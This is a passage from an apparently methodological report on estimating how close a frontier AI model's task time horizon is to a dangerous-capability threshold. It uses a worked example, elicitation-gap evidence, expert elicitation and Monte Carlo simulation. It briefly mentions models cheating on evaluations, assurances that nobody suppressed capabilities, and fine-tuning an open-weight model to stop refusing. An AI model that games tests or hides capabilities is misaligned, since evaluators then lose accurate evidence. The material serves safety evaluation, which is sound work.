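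Causal models are still needed, because every capability threshold depends on one, even if nobody has written it down. METR used an informal causal model when it judged that OpenAI's models would stay below a dangerous level for six months. One of its concerns was AI that makes AI researchers ten times faster. METR reasoned that this would take close to full automation of engineering, because reviewing and correcting AI-written code probably takes more than a tenth of the time a person would need to write it, at least in some areas. A model that still failed half of its 20-hour tasks seemed unlikely to speed researchers up that much.

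Koessler and colleagues advise letting risk estimates inform the thresholds and then relying mainly on capability. This suggests using a causal model to choose T, and a compute or trend model to predict how close the developer's AI is to T.

### The running example

The example that runs through the rest of the method follows this division. It is invented, including all its numbers. A developer has decided that a model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours needs stronger safeguards. It tests every three months and wants to know how high the horizon might be by the next test:

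H = H0 × G × 2^(t/D)

H0 is the measured horizon, D is the doubling time and t is three months. G is the elicitation factor, which is the elicitation gap expressed as a ratio, so G = 1.5 means better prompting, tools or fine-tuning would raise the horizon by 50%.

METR used a similar structure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It repeatedly resampled its data, estimated a horizon and a growth rate from each sample, and multiplied the horizon by the growth expected by April 2026. It did not use a separate elicitation factor, but checked whether other scaffolds or larger budgets would have raised the result.

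Taking base-2 logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log2 H = log2 H0 + log2 G + t/D

Each term is now a number of doublings. Suppose the developer measures 8 hours and tries G = 1.5 and D = 4 months. The terms are 3, 0.58 and 0.75, which add up to 4.33, or about 20 hours. The 40-hour threshold is log2 40, or 5.32, so the predicted horizon is about one doubling below it. A reader can check a simulated result by hand in the same way.

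Even if the developer knew that G was 1.5 and D was 4 months, it would have to act well before it measured 40 hours, because a measured horizon of 16 hours would already mean reaching 40 hours by the next test. Uncertainty about the inputs lowers the action line further. A lower action line has the practical advantage that a developer may be able to measure it even if it can't measure the threshold directly, since METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

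### Writing the input list

Before giving any input a range, the developer should write down what each one means and where the evidence will come from. For the example, the list might look like this:

| Input | Unit | Role | Source of evidence | Can the uncertainty be reduced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon, H0 | Hours of skilled-human time, at 50% success | Starting point | The latest test | Yes, with more tasks and better human timings |
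| Elicitation factor, G | None (a ratio) | Corrects for weak elicitation in that test | Gaps in earlier models; further attempts at elicitation | Yes, by trying harder to elicit |
| Doubling time, D | Months | Sets growth until the next test | Horizons of past models; the developer's training plans | Partly, since the future pace may differ from the past |
| Time to next test, t | Months | Sets how long growth continues | The testing schedule | Fixed at 3 by the developer |
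| Threshold, T | Hours, as for H0 | The level to compare with H | A causal model and expert judgement | Held at 40 in the example |

The unit has to include the success rate. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes but an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, so mixing the two would introduce a five-fold error. The last column shows where spending money could shrink the margin. It also separates uncertain inputs from choices such as t, which the developer can make smaller and which doesn't need a distribution.

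Defining G carefully also keeps the developer from counting one uncertainty twice. Testers have been getting better at elicitation, so the growth in past horizons already includes some of that improvement. If G also covered tools invented over the next three months, the prediction would include them in both G and D. In the example, G therefore covers only what the best methods available at the time of the test would add. Using published forecasts can lead to the same double counting. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Pimpale and colleagues solved about 33% of a set of software problems using a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold solved 62%. They made separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation, and a developer that started from the strong one shouldn't add the full gap again.

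Errors in the test can also affect several inputs at once. When METR removed seven problematic tasks, the horizons of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose by about 28%. That changes H0 but not the growth between the two models, so widening the range for D to allow for faulty tasks would be a mistake. The link between inputs is less obvious in a compute model. Whitfill and colleagues derived their rate of algorithmic progress from the observed growth in horizons and their estimate of the elasticity. If the true elasticity is lower than their estimate, algorithms must have improved faster to produce the same growth, and the two errors largely cancel. Someone who treated the two inputs as independent would combine high elasticity with fast algorithmic progress and predict faster growth than the data support.

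Leaving an input out because it has no data is worse. Ignoring the elicitation gap, G, amounts to assuming that there is none, as with the hacking benchmark, and lowers the prediction from 20 hours to about 13. Anthropic had no good metric for the gains from accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation, so it used calendar time instead and set a six-month trigger for new assessments. This is crude, but more sensible than leaving the input out.

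Some entries may have no number. METR relied on assurances from OpenAI that OpenAI had shared any elicitation techniques known to improve performance drastically, and that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities. METR published these assurances as assumptions and stated that it hadn't verified them independently. It also made its forecast conditional on no major breakthrough occurring. A developer that can't put a probability on a breakthrough should at least state the condition beside the result, since a wider range for D can't fully correct for a formula with the wrong form.

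## Giving each input a probability distribution

In the running example, the measured horizon, the elicitation factor and the doubling time still need distributions. Test results provide most of the evidence for the horizon, but the other two inputs require more judgement.

### Sampling error in a test score

The simplest indicator is a score on independent tasks that the model either passes or fails. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger set that the evaluators could have used. For a score s on n tasks, the standard error is then

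SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

This formula gave the 4 points for the hacking benchmark. It is unreliable near 0% and 100%, which is a problem because a model that is only starting to acquire a dangerous skill will score near 0%. If the model fails all 20 tasks in a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the developer knew that the model could never succeed.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend either the Wilson interval, which corrects for this, or a simple Bayesian calculation. The Bayesian version starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. After S successes in N tasks, the distribution of the true success rate is

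Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S)

where the beta distribution is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a model that fails all 20 tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 16%, so the developer can't rule out that the model would succeed once in every seven attempts. The usual formula is also slightly overconfident on longer tests. In simulations with 100 tasks, Bowyer and colleagues found that its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

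The standard error is larger when tasks are related. Benchmarks often contain families of related tasks, such as several attacks on the same piece of software or many variants of one puzzle. A model that solves one variant will usually solve the others, so ten variants provide much less information than ten unrelated tasks. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error was 1.9 times as large on a set of maths questions translated into several languages, and three times as large on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

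Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows the effect with the number of problems held at 100. When each problem came from its own template, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points. Statisticians correct for grouping by multiplying the standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of tasks per family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. In Qiu's data, ρ was about 0.74 for the maths variants but only about 0.04 for software tasks from the same code repository, so a developer has to estimate it for its own benchmark.

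Suppose the 150 tasks in the hacking benchmark form 30 families of five, with ρ = 0.3. The standard deviation is then multiplied by the square root of 2.2, or about 1.5, and rises from 4 points to 6. Even with no elicitation gap and no growth, the probability of exceeding the threshold rises from 7% to 16%.

Running the model several times on each task averages out the randomness in its performance on that task, but not the randomness in which tasks ended up in the test. In an example of Miller's where task difficulty is spread evenly, repeated attempts can therefore remove at most two thirds of the variance.

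### From scores to a time horizon

A time horizon comes from a fitted curve, so the formula for a simple score doesn't apply. The usual alternative is the *bootstrap*, which estimates how much a result would vary by repeatedly resampling the data. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, describes a bootstrap with three levels. For one model, it works like this:

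1. Draw task families at random until there are as many as in the real test. Each draw is from the full list, so some families appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw tasks within each of those families in the same way, then draw runs within each task.
3. Fit the success curve to the resampled results and record the 50% horizon.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded horizons is the 95% interval.

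If the evaluators drew individual tasks instead of whole families, the interval would be too narrow for the same reason as before. METR also gives each task in a large family less weight so that no single family dominates the result.

The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of families. Qiu's 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, but only 85% of the time with ten. With two code repositories the figure was 53%, and with one it was zero, because there was nothing to resample. A developer in this position can estimate ρ from earlier models' results on the same benchmark and widen the simple interval accordingly. This brought Qiu's coverage back to between 93% and 98% for ordinary success rates, though not when the score counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. (Developers don't have to write all of this themselves, since *evalci* (2026)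 describes a Python library for such calculations.)

METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. Each end of the interval differs from the estimate by a factor of about 2.2, so a normal distribution for the logarithm of the horizon is a natural choice.

The running example uses a normal distribution for log2 H0 with mean 3, which corresponds to the measured 8 hours, and standard deviation 0.51. The 95% interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 0.51, or roughly 2 to 4, which corresponds to 4 to 16 hours. This is slightly narrower than METR's interval in relative terms.

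### How large are elicitation gaps?

The elicitation factor G needs a reference point, because a model can always do a little better with more work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets the reference at the amount of prompting, fine-tuning and extra computation that a motivated bad actor would carry out, but does not specify how much effort evaluators should put in. The EU Code similarly calls for state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' reporting on this point and found specific methods only for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

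Some of the largest measured gains come from letting a model work for longer. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, varied the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) available for each task. For the same frontier models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the 80% time horizon on narrow hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14, a factor of seven, or 2.8 doublings.

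The longer a task takes a person, the more tokens a model needs for it, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's tests is a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

The gains are much smaller elsewhere. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) raised token budgets from the levels evaluators typically use. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Nearly doubling the budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, added only 0.3 points, and a far larger budget increase on a medical benchmark added no more than that.

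AISI reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the token budget is raised from 1 million, but the typical budget for SWE-Bench Pro was already 16 million. The gap therefore depends heavily on the budget the developer used in its own test, and a figure from someone else's test may be badly wrong for it.

McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit more than one answer, which raised scores by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the gain was 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9 when it didn't. The relevant figure depends on the threat. A hacker usually finds out whether an attack worked, while someone following a model's instructions in a laboratory might not find out for weeks.

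Better scaffolding can make a huge difference, as Project Naptime did, but it doesn't always. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with two that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. Claude Code did better than METR's scaffold in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, about what chance would produce, and Codex did better in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million barely changed the time horizon.

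These results conflict with AISI's less than they seem to, because METR's smaller budget was already more than three times AISI's lowest one and the tasks were different. The gains from scaffolding and from longer runs also overlap. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that most of the gap between scaffolds disappeared when the slower one got more time, which suggests that the better scaffold had mainly made the model faster. A developer that multiplied the two gains would therefore count part of the improvement twice.

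Fine-tuning is harder to study from outside because it requires access to the model's weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues studied it at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained the model to stop refusing and to do as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks, as a well-funded attacker might. Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests, partly because the model no longer refused. Taking the most common answer from many attempts added nothing on the two biology tests where they tried it. A list of elicitation techniques is therefore a poor guide to how large the gap is unless somebody has measured what each one adds.

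### Why the gap moves the estimate upward

Since a test result is a lower bound on what the model can do, G should be at least 1, and its distribution has to be centred above 1. (Cheating on the test is an exception, and evaluators have to screen for it separately.)

Widening the error bar around the 8-hour estimate isn't enough, because G also shifts the estimate itself. In the running example, log2 G has a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25. The median of G is therefore 2^0.5, or about 1.4, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.0.

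| Treatment of the elicitation gap | Median horizon today | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 8 hours | 14 hours |
| Wider error bar only | 8 hours | 15 hours |
| Shift and wider error bar | 11 hours | 22 hours |

The shift matters much more than the wider error bar, which has little effect because independent errors add in squares, so √(0.51² + 0.25²) is only 0.57. About 2% of this distribution lies below G = 1, where values are impossible, but the effect is negligible and the normal distribution makes the calculation easy to check.

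These numbers are reasonable only for a developer that has already tested thoroughly. If it had stopped at 2.5 million tokens on tasks like AISI's, a median of 1.4 would be far too low. It would do better to keep raising the budget until the score levels off, and use G for whatever gap probably remains. But the score may not level off, since all ten models in AISI's hacking tests were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models also tend to gain more from large budgets than older ones, so the gaps in earlier models may understate the gap in the next one.

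### Turning an expert's judgement into a distribution

Setting a distribution for the doubling time D requires both historical data and a judgment about how likely the trend is to change. METR's original paper estimated a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Models from 2024 alone gave 143 days, well below that interval. The interval reflects uncertainty from limited data and assumes that a single trend continues. The paper attributes most of the uncertainty in its forecasts to possible changes in the trend and to doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work.

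Suppose an expert thinks that the doubling time over the next three months is as likely to be above 4 months as below, and is 90% sure that it lies between 2.9 and 5.6 months. A lognormal distribution is suitable because a doubling time can't be negative and because the expert is probably thinking in ratios. Since 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is

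σ = ln(5.6 / 2.9) / (2 × 1.645) = 0.658 / 3.29 = 0.20

The developer should also check that the median fits. Here 4 / 2.9 is 1.38 and 5.6 / 4 is 1.40, which are close enough. If the expert had said 3 to 9 months, the upper ratio would be much larger than the lower one, and the developer would need to use a more skewed distribution, or at least ask what the expert had in mind.

A beta distribution is better for a probability because it stays between 0 and 1. Its two parameters have no equally simple formula, so analysts use a computer to find values that match the expert's answers. For example, a median of 30% and a 90% interval of 15% to 50% roughly match a beta distribution with parameters 5.5 and 12.4. By the rule for test scores, that is about what someone would believe after seeing four or five successes in 16 trials. It is worth asking the expert whether their judgement is really as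 informative as 16 trials.

### Delphi rounds and calibration questions

Experts tend to give intervals that are too narrow. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce this with a version of the Delphi method. Experts first estimate alone, so that nobody simply follows the most senior person in the room. For each quantity, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. The group then discusses the answers and the reasoning behind them, and everyone can revise their own answers before the analysts combine them.

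The questions also have to connect to something measurable. Murray and colleagues ask what would follow if a particular benchmark task were the hardest one that a model could reliably solve. An expert might estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware with that model's help. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve from test results to each input of the risk model. (Their results for cyber attacks belong with the published case.)

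Calibration questions test whether an expert's intervals contain the right answer as often as the expert claims. The organisers ask, say, 20 questions to which they know the answers, and the expert gives a 90% interval for each. About 18 of the intervals should contain the right answer. If only 12 do, the expert's "90%" intervals are in effect 60% intervals. A 60% interval extends 0.84 standard deviations either side of the middle instead of 1.645, so the developer should roughly double its calculated standard deviation. For the doubling time, σ would go from 0.20 to about 0.39. Twenty questions are a small sample, though, and an expert who is well calibrated on past events may still be overconfident about future AI.

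Murray and colleagues give their experts calibration exercises and have experienced forecasters challenge their reasoning. They also gave one cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting rationale. The reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one person and shows only that he could spot bad estimates, not that the real ones were accurate.

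One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the relevant threat, so Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five different experts. Its answers changed little when they swapped one benchmark for another that tests similar skills, and the trends in its answers closely matched those of one of two human groups. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and five answers from one language model are likely to miss the same things, so it would be unwise to treat them as five independent opinions.

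### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose one expert thinks the doubling time is about 3 months, another thinks it is about 6, and both are fairly confident (σ = 0.1). There are two common ways to combine their estimates.

In a *mixture*, the analyst picks one expert at random for each simulated draw and samples from that expert's distribution. The combined distribution has two peaks, and its 90% interval runs from 2.6 to 6.8 months.

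The analyst can instead average the quantiles: the two medians, the two 5th percentiles, and so on. This gives a median of 4.5 months and a narrow 90% interval, from 3.8 to 5.3, that contains neither expert's best guess. The mixture gives a 47% chance that the doubling time is below 3.5 months, while the averaged distribution gives less than 1%.

Averaging makes sense when the experts share the same evidence and differ mostly through noise, since the errors partly cancel. A mixture makes more sense when they hold different theories. For example, if one expects AI to speed up its own development and another expects a shortage of chips, a compromise between them describes a future that neither expects. For a safety margin, the mixture is usually the better default because averaging can remove the possibility that the margin is meant to guard against. But one badly calibrated expert out of ten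 can determine most of the mixture's upper tail, so the developer should check whose estimates produce the tail before relying on it.

Murray and colleagues use a mixture and take all the inputs in each draw from the same expert, which keeps each expert's views together. If one expert is pessimistic about every step of an attack, the simulation includes cases where every step is easy, instead of pairing that expert's view of one step with an optimist's view of the next.

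### The example's distributions, and how they could mislead

For simplicity, the running example uses only the expert with a median of 4 months. The inputs are then:

| Input | Distribution | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon, H0 | log2 H0 normal, mean 3, s.d. 0.51 | 8 hours | 4 to 16 hours |
| Elicitation factor, G | log2 G normal, mean 0.5, s.d. 0.25 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
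| Doubling time, D | lognormal, s.d. of ln D 0.2 | 4 months | 2.7 to 5.9 months |
| Time to next test, t | fixed | 3 months | – |
| Threshold, T | fixed for now | 40 hours | – |

A safety margin depends mainly on the probability of values outside the 95% intervals, where the evidence is weakest, even though the intervals themselves look sensible. An expert's 90% interval doesn't specify the 99th percentile, so that value comes from the chosen distribution, and a normal distribution has thin tails. The normal distribution for log2 H0 gives about a 0.13% chance that the true horizon is above 23 hours. A Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom has fatter tails, and with the same 95% interval it can give a chance of about 0.7%, five times as high. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their method. Their experts' intervals describe uncertainty about averages,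 so the method probably underestimates total risk where a few enormous losses dominate. They suggest modelling such losses separately.

Hard limits are riskier still. If a developer lets G vary evenly between 1 and 2, the simulation can never produce a value above 2. An analyst can easily make this mistake by treating an expert's "highest plausible value" as a maximum. An expert who is 90% confident in a symmetric interval leaves a 5% chance that the true value is above it. The example's distribution for G isn't much better, because the factor of seven that AISI measured is more than nine standard deviations above the mean. A developer that isn't sure it has tested thoroughly could add a second possibility to the mixture, such as a 5% chance that its testers have missed a technique worth a factor of four.

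The example also treats the inputs as independent. This is defensible for H0 and D because errors in the test mostly shift all models' horizons together, as with METR's faulty tasks. Independence is harder to defend for G and D. On hacking tasks, AISI found that the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4 months to 2.5 months, which is below the example's 95% interval. So a developer that tests with too small a token budget will probably underestimate the elicitation gap and overestimate the doubling time, and both errors make its model look further from the threshold than it is.

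## Running the uncertainty through the model by Monte Carlo

Each uncertain input in the running example now has a distribution. The developer still needs a distribution for H, the horizon at the next test, and above all the probability that H is above 40 hours. Calibration laboratories have the same problem when they combine several uncertain readings into one result. A standard reference for them, *Evaluation of measurement data* (International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), 2008), known as JCGM 101, covers both a short formula and a simulation method.

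### Adding up the variances

The formula replaces the predictive model with a straight line near the central values of the inputs. If the inputs are independent, the standard deviation u of the output Y follows from

u² = (s1 × u1)² + (s2 × u2)² + (s3 × u3)² + …

where u1 is the standard deviation of the first input and s1 is the slope, meaning how much Y changes when that input rises by one unit.

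In the running example, Y is log2 H, the sum of log2 H0, log2 G and t/D. The first two slopes are 1. The distribution for the doubling time D is in terms of its natural logarithm, and a small rise in ln D lowers t/D by 0.75 times as much when D is 4 months and t is 3. So

u² = 0.51² + 0.25² + (0.75 × 0.2)² = 0.345

and u is 0.59. The central value is 3 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 4.25. The threshold, log2 40 = 5.32, is 1.82 standard deviations higher, and a normal variable lands that far above its mean about 3.4% of the time.

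This takes a minute on a calculator, and it is accurate here because the model is nearly linear in logarithms. Applying the same formula and inputs to H in hours gives a central value of 19 hours and a standard deviation of 7.7 hours. The threshold is then 2.7 standard deviations away, and the exceedance probability is 0.3%, about a tenth of the first answer. This second answer is too low because H is a product, so its distribution has a long upper tail, and a symmetric bell curve in hours misses most of it.

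The formula therefore requires the model to be nearly linear over the likely range of the inputs. Even for a perfectly linear model, the formula gives only a standard deviation, and converting that to a probability requires the output to be close to normally distributed. It may not be if one dominant input has a different distribution. OIML gives an example in which four inputs are added together, three with a standard deviation of 1 and one with a uniform distribution and a standard deviation of 10. The formula gives a 95% interval of ±19.9, but the correct interval is ±17.0.

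The error there is on the cautious side, but a normal approximation can also underestimate the risk. If the developer allows for a 5% chance that it missed an elicitation technique that would multiply H by four, the distribution for log2 H has a second, smaller peak two doublings above the main one. The 99th percentile of H is then about 108 hours, but a normal distribution for log2 H with the same mean and standard deviation gives 67 hours.

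### The simulation, step by step

Monte Carlo simulation avoids both assumptions. It draws the inputs at random from their distributions many times and runs the model on each draw. OIML sets out the procedure in roughly these steps:

1. Choose the number of draws, N.
2. For each draw, take one random value of every input from its distribution.
3. Put those values into the predictive model and record the output.
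4. Sort the N outputs from lowest to highest.
5. Take their average as the estimate of Y and their standard deviation as its uncertainty.
6. Read percentiles off the sorted list. With 10,000 draws, the 95th percentile is the 9,500th value.

To get the exceedance probability, the developer also counts the outputs above the threshold and divides by N. For the running example, the whole calculation is a few lines of code:

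```
for i = 1 to N:
    h = normal(mean 3, sd 0.51)           # log2 of measured horizon
    g = normal(mean 0.5, sd 0.25)         # log2 of elicitation factor
    D = exp(normal(mean ln 4, sd 0.2))    # doubling time in months
    Y[i] = h + g + 3 / D                  # log2 of horizon at next test

sort Y
p95      = 2 ^ Y[0.95 * N]
p_exceed = (number of Y above log2(40)) / N
```

Suppose the first draw has a measured horizon of 10.6 hours (h = 3.4), an elicitation factor of 1.23 (g = 0.3) and a doubling time of 3.5 months. The sum is 3.4 + 0.3 + 0.86 = 4.56, or about 24 hours, which is below the threshold. If the second draw has h = 4.1, g = 0.7 and D = 4.5 months, the sum is 5.47, or about 44 hours, and the draw counts as exceeding the threshold.

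As N grows, the results settle at these values:

| Result | log2 of hours | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.27 | – |
| Standard deviation | 0.59 | – |
| 2.5th percentile | 3.11 | 9 |
| Median | 4.26 | 19 |
| 95th percentile | 5.24 | 38 |
| 97.5th percentile | 5.42 | 43 |
| 99th percentile | 5.64 | 50 |

A developer that has just measured a horizon of 8 hours, a fifth of the 40-hour threshold, should expect a horizon of around 19 hours by the next test, with a 3.7% chance that it exceeds the threshold.

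Percentiles convert directly between log2 H and H, but means don't. The mean of H is about 21 hours, higher than the 19 hours given by converting the mean of log2 H (2^4.27), because a few very long horizons raise the average in hours. A developer that reports a single central figure should say which one it is.

The simulation can also be used to check the formula. OIML recommends calculating the 95% interval both ways and accepting the formula if the endpoints agree to the precision needed. Here the formula gives 3.10 to 5.40 and the simulation gives 3.11 to 5.42. That is close enough if the developer wants the standard deviation to one significant digit, but not if it wants two. The check is valid only for the interval tested, so a developer that cares about the 99th percentile has to compare that as well.

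Changing an assumption usually means changing one line of code. Adding the 5% chance of a missed technique, for example, raises the exceedance probability from 3.7% to about 8%. The threshold T can also vary. In *Efficient Monte Carlo methods for estimating failure probabilities*, Alban, Darji and colleagues (2017) describe a framework for nuclear plants in which the load on a component and its capacity to withstand it are both random. The simulation counts the runs in which load exceeds capacity. A developer can do the same by drawing T along with the other inputs. If log2 T has a standard deviation of 0.25 (a 95% interval of about 28 to 56 hours), the exceedance probability is 4.9%.

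When comparing such variants, it helps to reuse the same random numbers. Otherwise some of the difference between two results will be luck.

### How many draws are enough

The simulated probability is itself an estimate, and its standard error has the same formula as a test score's, with the number of draws in place of the number of tasks. For an exceedance probability of 3.7% and 10,000 draws, the standard error is 0.19 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 0.4 points either side. Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws.

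For small probabilities, the error matters in relation to the probability itself. An error of 0.4 points is tolerable for a probability of 3.7%, but would make an estimate of 0.1% worthless. Only the draws that exceed the threshold carry information about how often that happens, and with p = 0.1% there would be about ten of them in 10,000. This table shows how many draws it takes to estimate p to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence:

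| Exceedance probability | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 3.7% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 380,000 |
| 0.01% | 3.8 million |
| 0.0001% | 380 million |

For a formula as simple as the running example's, most of this takes little computing time. OIML estimated in 2008 that a million draws from a simple model would take a few seconds on a personal computer, with much of that time spent on sorting. It also describes a way to avoid choosing N in advance. The analyst runs the simulation in batches of, say, 10,000 draws, compares the results across batches, and stops when twice the standard error of the average result is smaller than the error they can accept. Estimating the 3.7% to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 15 batches.

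A developer that must show the probability is below a limit should also allow for sampling error. Alban and colleagues do this with an upper confidence bound, which for 95% confidence is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. Suppose the limit is 5%. If 15 of 400 draws exceed the threshold, the estimate is 3.75% but the bound is 5.3%, so the developer can't yet claim to be under the limit. With the same estimate from 10,000 draws, the bound would be about 4%. US nuclear regulation has a similar requirement for keeping a reactor below a temperature limit. A plant operator can meet it by simulating an accident many times and comparing an upper confidence bound with the limit.

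The bound covers only the error from using a finite number of draws. More draws make the 3.7% more precise, but they don't correct any errors in the distributions for G and D, which are the developer's judgement. Once the sampling error is small compared with the uncertainty about the inputs, there is little point in running many more draws.

### Getting more from each draw

Some predictive models are too slow to run a million times. One that simulates every step of a cyber attack might take minutes per run. As a fallback, OIML suggests doing 50 or 100 runs, taking the mean and standard deviation of the results, and assuming the output is normally distributed. This accounts for a nonlinear model, but the estimate of the tail comes from the assumed normal shape, so it is usually better to choose the draws more carefully.

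*Latin hypercube sampling* spreads the draws evenly across each input's distribution, so no part is over-represented by chance. With 1,000 draws, it divides each distribution into 1,000 equally likely slices, takes one value from every slice, and pairs the values of different inputs at random.

Latin hypercube sampling works best when the output is roughly a sum of separate contributions from the inputs. In the running example, it would estimate the mean of log2 H very accurately. But an exceedance is a yes-or-no result, which such a sum describes poorly, so Alban and colleagues warn that the method may not help much on its own with an exceedance probability.

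They get better results by combining Latin hypercube sampling with *conditional Monte Carlo*, which replaces each draw's yes-or-no result with a probability. In the running example, the developer would draw only G and D, then calculate the exact probability that H0 is high enough to cross the threshold. If a draw has log2 G = 0.5 and D = 4 months, log2 H0 would have to be above 5.32 − 0.5 − 0.75 = 4.07, which is 2.1 standard deviations above its mean. The probability of that is 1.8%. The average of these probabilities over all draws is the exceedance probability. Every draw now contributes to the estimate, and with 10,000 draws the error shrinks from 0.4 percentage points to about 0.1. The probabilities also vary smoothly with the inputs, which is why Latin hypercube sampling works better on them than on yes-or-no results.

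For rarer events, analysts often use *importance sampling*. They draw from a different distribution that produces exceedances more often, then correct for having done so by giving each draw a weight:

weight = (probability density under the original distribution) / (density under the new one)

The exceedance probability is the total weight of the draws above the threshold, divided by N. If the developer moves the mean of log2 H0 from 3 to 4, about 46% of draws exceed 40 hours, instead of 3.7%. Values of H0 near 16 hours become about seven times as common as under the original distribution, so a draw there gets a weight of about 0.15. The developer then needs roughly a third as many draws for the same accuracy. The saving is much larger for rare events. If the threshold were 100 hours, the exceedance probability would be about 0.003%, and 10,000 ordinary draws would probably include none above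 it.

Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, notes that importance sampling can turn an intractable problem into an easy one but can also give infinite variance. This happens when the new distribution is too narrow. In the running example, a standard deviation below about 0.36 for log2 H0 would cause this. Most draws would then look fine, but occasionally one would fall far out in the tail with an enormous weight and greatly change the estimate. A simple precaution is to check whether a few draws account for most of the total weight.

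Alban and colleagues think other methods may be more effective than theirs for probabilities below about one in 10,000. One is subset simulation, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. A developer could estimate the probability of exceeding 40 hours, then the probability of exceeding 60 given that 40 is exceeded, and so on, and multiply them. An estimate of such a small probability is only as credible as the far tails of the input distributions.

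### Inputs that move together

So far, each input has been drawn independently of the others. Touzet and colleagues report that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook dependence between probabilities. In the running example, this dependence matters about as much as any other factor.

H0 and G are likely to be positively correlated. If a developer rushes its evaluation, faulty tasks are more likely to have held down the measured horizon, so the true H0 may be higher than the test suggests. The testers are also more likely to have left some capability unelicited, which makes G higher too. Positive correlation adds 2 × ρ × 0.51 × 0.25 to the variance of log2 H, where ρ is the correlation between log2 H0 and log2 G.

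| Correlation between H0 and G (in logs) | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.2% |
| 0 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 8.7% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the 95th percentile rises from 38 hours to 42, past the threshold. The median hardly changes, so a developer that looked only at the median wouldn't notice the problem. Few developers will have tested enough models to estimate this correlation well, but the table shows that even with perfect correlation, the probability of exceeding the threshold is less than 9%.

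Testing with too small a token budget also links G and D, but this link matters less. A correlation of −0.5 between their logarithms raises the exceedance probability only from 3.7% to about 4.5%. D contributes little to the uncertainty over three months, so its dependence on other inputs has little effect.

The most transparent way to produce correlated draws is a *shared factor*. The developer draws one standard normal number F, which stands for the common cause (here, how rushed the evaluation was), and two independent ones, e1 and e2. It then combines them:

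z1 = √ρ × F + √(1 − ρ) × e1

z2 = √ρ × F + √(1 − ρ) × e2

Both z1 and z2 are standard normal, with correlation ρ. The developer sets log2 H0 = 3 + 0.51 × z1 and log2 G = 0.5 + 0.25 × z2, and the rest of the code stays the same. When many normal inputs are correlated in different ways, OIML uses the Cholesky decomposition of their covariance matrix (a table of all their variances and covariances).

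Sometimes the developer can remove the dependence. OIML points out that dependent inputs may be functions of more basic, independent ones. The compute model of Whitfill and colleagues, for example, derived the rate of algorithmic progress from the observed growth in horizons and the elasticity. An analyst could draw the observed growth and the elasticity independently and calculate the rate of progress in each draw. High elasticity would then go with slower algorithmic progress without the analyst having to estimate a correlation.

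A *copula* is more general. It describes how inputs depend on each other separately from the distribution of each one, so it works when one input is normal and another follows, say, a beta distribution. With the most common type, the Gaussian copula, the developer:

1. draws correlated standard normal numbers, as above
2. converts each one to its percentile, so that 1.645 becomes the 95th
3. looks up that percentile in the input's own distribution

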